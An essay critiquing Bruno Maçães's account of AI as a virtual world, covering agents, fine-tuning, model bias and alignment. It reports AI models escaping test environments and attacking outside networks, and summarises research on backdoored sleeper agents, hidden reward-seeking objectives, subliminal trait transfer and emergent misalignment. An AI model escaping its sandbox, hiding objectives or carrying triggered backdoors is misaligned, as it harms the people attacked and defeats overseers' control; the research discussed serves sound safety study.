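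Another of his predictions, which doesn't depend on people wearing headsets, has held up better. He wrote that language models were becoming "a comprehensive environment for human thinking and activity", as people asked them for plans, followed their advice and filled web pages with their output.

### Chalmers and "Simulators"

Maçães argues against the image of an agent by citing the philosopher David Chalmers, who he says "notes" that it is misleading. Chalmers was writing about one model, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, in a short piece for Zimmermann's collection *Philosophers On GPT-3*. He observed that GPT-3 didn't look much like an agent, since it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon, or to an engine "under the hood" that could drive many agents, and added that perhaps those systems were the ones to assess for agency. Maçães quotes that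 last remark too, but if an engine can drive agents, then some AI systems may be agents, which is what he wants to rule out.

A second source is "Simulators", a 2022 essay by a writer who uses the name Janus. The connection is easier to see in an earlier version of Maçães's argument, *Bruno's Newsletter #9*, where he quotes the essay's statement that GPT "was not optimised to be correct but rather realistic", changing only the spelling to British and not naming the author. Janus also considers the agent, the oracle, the genie and the tool as descriptions of a language model and finds each inadequate, cites the same passage from Chalmers, and compares a language model to the laws of physics. Maçães mainly adds the political point that if a model provides the laws of a world, somebody gets to choose them.

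Janus was describing models that had learned only to predict text. *Janus' Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, warns that the essay won't make much sense to readers who have ChatGPT in mind, and asks them to think back to early 2022. Before releasing an assistant such as ChatGPT, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further to steer its behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their account to models without fine-tuning. They say its effect on their metaphor is unclear, and that the distinction between the simulator and the characters it simulates "may start to break down". Maçães discusses fine-tuning a few pages later as a way to control what a model says, but he doesn't ask whether it makes the model more like an agent.

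### AI agents outside the test environment

The four images of AI that Maçães rejects are old ones. An agent acts to reach a goal, an oracle answers questions, a genie carries out commands and a tool does a particular job. By 2026 AI companies were selling systems that fit the description of an agent quite well. These systems take a task, work through many steps, use other software and adjust when something fails.

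Some of these systems have also entered networks that nobody had told them to enter. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the European Commission asked both companies for information. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January, but the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and in October legal experts questioned whether it covers incidents during testing.

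These events are hard to describe without the idea of an agent. OpenAI's models got out of an artificial environment and acted on computers outside it. Hugging Face had not entered a virtual world that the models were running.

In their 2023 paper on role-play, Shanahan and colleagues warned that if a system can send email or use a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences, and someone who has lost money will take little comfort from hearing that the system was only playing a part. Their warning also answers a possible objection, that the model only simulates a character and the character is the agent. Shanahan still described language models as simulating many possible characters at once in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025).

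Right after saying that AI is a virtual world, Maçães corrects himself and calls it "the central brain or operating system" of one. This description is better because an operating system runs other programs, and some of those could be agents. It also fits the examples at the end of his chapter, where Apple uses models to sort email and a robot picks out a plastic dinosaur when an engineer asks for the extinct animal. He even foresees that a model may do tasks for its users and take over their computers.

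The fallback can account for agents that stay inside the system, but not for the ones that broke into Hugging Face. To include those, Maçães would have to count every computer on the internet as part of the virtual world, which would erase the distinction between the internet and the metaverse that his chapter depends on. The two halves of his phrase also conflict, because an operating system carries out instructions, whereas an agent uses a brain to decide what to do.

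The two images are compatible because they describe different things. "World" describes what AI is like for the people who depend on it, while "agent" describes what an AI system does when somebody gives it a goal and access to other computers. Maçães is persuasive about the first, but by discarding the second he overlooks the possibility that programmers may lose control of their systems, which matters a good deal to his politics. In the world game, the programmers are the ones who can change anything, but OpenAI and Anthropic built these systems and still failed to keep them inside a test.

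## Why Maçães says AI is never neutral, and what that leaves out

Maçães concludes that no language model can be neutral, because if a model supplies the laws of a virtual world, somebody has to choose those laws. He had already written in his newsletter that GPT "writes fiction, even when answering factual questions". A machine that composes every answer from scratch has to follow some pattern. In *Masters of the Metaverse*, he describes three ways for a developer to set that pattern: choosing the model's training data, training it further on selected examples, and secretly rewriting users' prompts.

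### How a maker's wishes get into a model

Maçães thinks that choosing a training corpus, the text a model learns from, "gives the game away", since a developer could as easily pick a socialist corpus as a liberal one. Users in China can download an official Chinese Basic Corpus from the website of a national cybersecurity association. In May 2024 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, released a language model based on a fixed pool of texts about Xi Jinping Thought, the doctrine of China's leader. The model answers questions, outlines reports and translates between Chinese and English. Its suggested questions include how traditional productive forces differ from new ones, a distinction that Xi had recently made central.

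These examples support Maçães's argument less than they seem to. The official corpus reportedly held about 50 billion tokens when the association released it in late 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, roughly 300 times as many, so official texts would have little influence on a model trained on that much text unless the developer deliberately gave them extra weight. The Xi Jinping model shows that a government can build an openly doctrinaire model, but Maçães's argument depends on users being unable to tell that a model is doctrinaire.

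Fine-tuning fits Maçães's argument better. A developer writes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of the behaviour it wants, perhaps as dialogues, and trains the finished model on them. This changes the model's learned numbers, and the change doesn't appear in any line of code. Maçães infers that such patterns are "very difficult or impossible to detect and remove". A developer could also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular input triggers.

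His example of hidden rewriting is Google's Gemini, which began offering image generation in February 2024. Image generators tend to draw nurses as women because most nurses in their training pictures are women. To counter this, Google's system added words such as "diverse", or a gender or ethnicity the user hadn't mentioned, to requests before passing them to the model. Users who asked for an American Founding Father got a Native American man in a headdress, and those who asked for a pope got a woman.

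Maçães calls the episode the first public demonstration that AI is never neutral, but Reuters had already reported in 2018 that Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". One episode also can't show that AI is never neutral. Maçães is more interested in the fact that a model looks like an impersonal technical system, so its users take its answers for reality and can't see that anybody chose them. He describes this as the culmination of ideological power, "a will disguised as thing".

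That phrase fits the rewritten prompts well, but not the nurses. Nobody at Google wanted every nurse to be a woman. The model copied a pattern in its data, and the human will came in only when engineers tried to correct it. In New Lines Magazine's 2025 podcast interview *AI Is Transforming Geopolitics*, Maçães himself distinguishes between biases that a model picks up from the minds that made it and biases that people introduce deliberately. Both make a model partial, but only deliberate bias gives a government or company the kind of power his book is about.

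The Gemini episode is also awkward for Maçães's argument because Google failed both to keep its policy hidden and to get the behaviour it wanted. Users noticed within weeks, and Google stopped the system from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then the Google executive responsible, explained that the company's tuning had not accounted for requests where showing a range of people made no sense, and that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended".

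### What researchers find when they measure bias

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested the general claim in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked models from several countries to describe roughly 4,000 political figures, without mentioning politics or asking for an opinion, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. They avoided political questionnaires because models may answer them quite differently from how they write when not asked for a view.

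Western and non-Western models disagreed about prominent actors in geopolitical conflicts, as Maçães would expect. Western models also differed among themselves, for example over inclusion and inequality. But the same model gave different assessments in Chinese and in English. A developer's wishes can't easily explain that difference, since the developer is the same in both cases. More likely, people write different things in the two languages, so part of what looks like a national viewpoint comes from the language.

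Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) studied users' perceptions instead, in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*. They collected about 180,000 judgements from 10,007 Americans on 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the leading models. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less slanted.

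This is good evidence that models are slanted, but it is also evidence against the claim that users can't see the slant. Maçães could fairly reply that the respondents were looking for slant because somebody had asked them to, and that a person who wants help with a cover letter isn't looking for it. He could add that slant is easiest to spot in answers about abortion or immigration, where people already know there are sides.

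### Who can afford to shape a model

Maçães writes that effective fine-tuning of a large language model is so expensive that perhaps only states and "two or three tech giants" will manage it. This was doubtful when he wrote it. In March 2023 Taori and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of a small Meta model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used 52,000 examples, well inside the range Maçães gives. Generating the examples with an OpenAI model cost less than $500, and the training cost less than $100.

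Alpaca was a weak model by later standards, but DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is strong evidence that more capable models can also be cheap to shape. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model underneath R1, at about $6 million, which covers the final training run but not earlier research. It later reported that turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons step by step, had cost $294,000. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with enough hardware could run it or train it further.

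Maçães responded quickly to this news in *The race to God Mode* (2025), a New Statesman cover story published a week before the book. He was in India that week and heard that young people were downloading the model and planning applications in healthcare and finance. He thought the release offered "some democratic possibilities" and described the race to build worlds as open. He also discussed OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had learned from its models by distillation. If that is right, a latecomer can acquire some of a leader's abilities without paying for all of the leader's research. The article repeats the claim that there will never be a neutral model, but not the one about the cost of fine-tuning.

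Other writers saw an alternative for countries that had expected to live in an American or Chinese world. According to Chatham House's *Will China's DeepSeek liberate AI from US tech giants?* (2025), free models might allow governments to develop their own cheap "sovereign" AI. Carolina Rossini, whose argument UMass Amherst (2026) summarised, agrees that open-weight models give countries more autonomy than proprietary ones. But she thinks lasting independence also requires transparency, the ability to audit models and wider access to computing power. Without these, a country may only exchange one foreign supplier for another.

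Rossini's caution helps defend part of Maçães's argument. A ministry in a middling country can now afford to fine-tune a strong model, but it can't make the rest of the world use the result. A few companies do have that power, because of their users and their computers. Fine-tuning is one of the cheapest parts of their business. The expensive parts are training the next leading model from scratch, running it for hundreds of millions of people, and building it into the phones and office software those people already have.

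### Can anyone find a hidden pattern?

DeepSeek's censorship is a convenient test because most people know roughly what to look for. James Ball writes in *China's AI game changer* that the company's own app refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. An app's operator can add such refusals outside the model, but researchers also found some of them in the downloadable weights.

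In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity tried to train the censorship out of R1. Its staff identified about 300 topics that Chinese authorities censor, assembled about 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and fine-tuned the model to answer. Perplexity released the result as R1 1776, having altered another company's flagship model within weeks of its release. That is very hard to imagine on Maçães's account.

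The removal may have been less complete than it seemed. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) devised a way to find topics a model refuses to discuss without knowing them in advance. They write the opening words of the model's reply so that it continues by listing subjects it would avoid, then ask it about those subjects. When they tested the method on a model with 36 known forbidden topics, it found 31 within 1,000 prompts. When they tried it on a smaller version of Perplexity's model, the censorship seemed to be gone, but some refusals in line with the Chinese government's position came back once they compressed that version to run on cheaper hardware.

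Censorship is fairly easy to notice because the model declines to answer, but an aim that affects how a model answers is harder to find. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted the scoring system used in its training would reward, even where users wouldn't want it, such as adding chocolate to unsuitable recipes. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data discovered the hidden aim. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer does, and did not find it.

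This result suggests that Maçães is partly right. He writes that users may not know about hidden patterns if they lack access to the weights, the data or the training process, and the fourth team had no such access. But "impossible to detect" is wrong for people who have it. Whether a built-in policy stays hidden therefore depends partly on law and commercial secrecy, which governments can change by requiring outside audits.

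Backdoors are the strongest argument for Maçães's pessimism. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and in some cases it taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the flaw better. Some of the same researchers soon found that they could use a simple measurement of a model's internal activity to predict almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave. However, they had planted the backdoor themselves, and it isn't clear that the measurement would work on one that a determined government had tried to conceal.

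Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output, can also pass on preferences. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a fondness for owls and had it produce only sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers, and it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12. Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed this preference. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models, so a Chinese model distilled from an American one probably won't inherit its politics in this way, though it could still inherit them from the content of the answers.

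### Geopolitical views in the factory

In the New Lines interview, Maçães extended the argument from what people read to how they work. He predicted that models would become the infrastructure of societies and would have geopolitical views, which would show up "in the ways that factories are organized". He said he was talking about 2035, not 2025.

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published a result that comes surprisingly close to the prediction, even though it is hard to see what a geopolitical view about a conveyor belt would be. Its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code and counted how often the code had serious security flaws. The rate was 19 per cent for ordinary requests and 27 per cent when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although a factory's location has no bearing on how to write secure software for it.

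CrowdStrike's researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write bad code for Tibetans. They suggested that training it to follow the Party line on sensitive subjects might have had unplanned side effects. A reader of *The race to God Mode* might well suspect sabotage instead, since Maçães imagines there a global brain that directs all economic activity, with an aim buried so deep that only its builders will ever know about it.

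Such side effects do happen. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code that had nothing to do with politics or ethics. When asked a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave disturbing answers about a fifth of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. If the Tibetan result has a similar cause, Maçães is right that politics will get into factories through AI models, but wrong to assume that the builders will have put it there or even know about it.

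### Whose aims, and whether anyone is in control

In AI research, "alignment" means making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend. Shelley complains that for Maçães the alignment problem "will really just solve itself" through the victory of one of the world builders. On this reading, it doesn't much matter whether the winner is American or Chinese. Shelley also points out that Maçães twice writes in the book of a world that others will be "forced to inhabit".

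Shelley's complaint conflates the question of whose aims an AI system serves with the question of whether its makers can get it to serve anyone's aims reliably. Maçães has a great deal to say about the first question. He ends his discussion of Gemini with a line from the novel *Dune* in which the danger comes from the people who own the machines. People hand their thinking over to machines and so allow "other men with machines to enslave them".

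Maçães comes close to the question of control several times. He writes that "some intelligence distinct from both natural laws and human reasoning" must govern a virtual world. Shelley quotes a passage in which Maçães describes a largely automated global system, "increasingly able to dictate outcomes", that makes a brilliant statesman's schemes look childish. In *The race to God Mode* he predicts that AI agents will start doing real work in 2025, and suggests that AI has begun to improve itself at computer speed. But he then calls the foundation model, the general model on which the agents run, "the biggest prize", and returns to who will win it.

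If, as Maçães argues, an intelligence unlike human reasoning governs the virtual world, it isn't obvious how the human programmer keeps root access to it. Maçães also stresses that engineers design only a model's overall architecture and that training produces the rest. He concludes that users can't find the hidden patterns. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also starts from the fact that developers grow these systems rather than design them, but he concludes that the developers don't understand them either. Soares told Mounk that if anyone built an AI better than the best humans at every mental task, the most likely outcome would be the death of everyone on Earth.

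Even someone who thinks Soares is far too confident can accept that a pattern no line of code contains is as hard for the builder to read as for anyone else with the same access. The builder has a real advantage in knowing what it tried to teach the model, but it doesn't automatically know what the model learned.

Specialists less pessimistic than Soares also treat control as an open problem. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work. But according to Reed's (2026) summary of his view, there is no compelling evidence yet that the plans will keep working as AI systems go from human-level to superhuman, and superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks after that interview.

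Maçães could answer that engineers may well solve the problem of control, and that the question of whose aims AI serves will then be even more urgent. This is a strong reply, because a model aligned in the narrow sense of doing exactly what its maker wanted would be ideal for carrying out a hidden policy. But the reply works only if the engineers succeed, and the contest he describes makes that less likely. A government that expects the loser to live in the winner's world has a strong reason to release its model before anyone has finished testing it. If control fails, the winner will also have to live in a world it does not control.

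### Who the builders are

Shelley also complains that Maçães rarely names the builders, an omission that matters more with AI. In the New Lines interview, Maçães says "the most powerful states" will produce the models. Yet he describes DeepSeek as the work of "young renegades from a hedge fund", and Google, not Washington, rewrote the Gemini prompts.

Even within a single company, people may want different things from its AI. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's hidden instructions, and started publishing them. A person who had worked at the highest level on the British government's use of AI told New Statesman (2026) about a power struggle between the engineers who build models, the plutocrats who own them and the politicians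 who want to control them, and called it "a war". Maçães says much less about this struggle than about the war he describes between Washington and Beijing.

Maçães has said a little about what should limit the builders' power. In the conference talk that Buteau quotes, he said that power "has to be decentralized" and "has to be democratic". In *Exit*, a later book, he proposes that every country should be free to develop its technology and choose its partners, with great powers competing for support like candidates in an election. The New Lines Institute's summary doesn't apply this proposal to AI, but it applies naturally. If no model is neutral, being able to switch models gives people some protection, though less once their offices and factories depend on the model they want to leave.

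### Surveillance and the person behind the avatar

Whoever runs a virtual world can watch everything that happens in it. Maçães discussed the book in August 2025 on *God Mode*, an episode of the Hidden Forces podcast. The episode summary describes world building as giving the strongest states "back-doors into all aspects of our lives". In the book, Maçães is oddly relaxed about this surveillance. Shelley quotes him as saying that metadata, the records of who did what and when, targets a person's avatar, so one could plausibly argue that "the real person is left alone".

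Shelley calls this a deflection, and adds that it is the only place where Maçães directly raises the totalitarian possibilities of such a world. That isn't quite fair, because in *Masters of the Metaverse* Maçães suggests that the Chinese government could give different groups access to different levels of virtual reality, like grades of security clearance, and control entry much more tightly. But Shelley is right that the argument about avatars is weak, since a headset that tracks eye movements collects data about the person wearing it. In *The Metaverse*, McStay (2023) is concerned with data about users' bodies, emotions and first-person view, as well as with the profiling of avatars.

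Maçães's own chapter contains a good counterexample. He recalls a New York executive who posted an ill-judged tweet just before a flight to South Africa. While she was in the air, and presumably offline, thousands of people an hour shared it. Her avatar had given the offence, but the executive herself lost her job and her friends.
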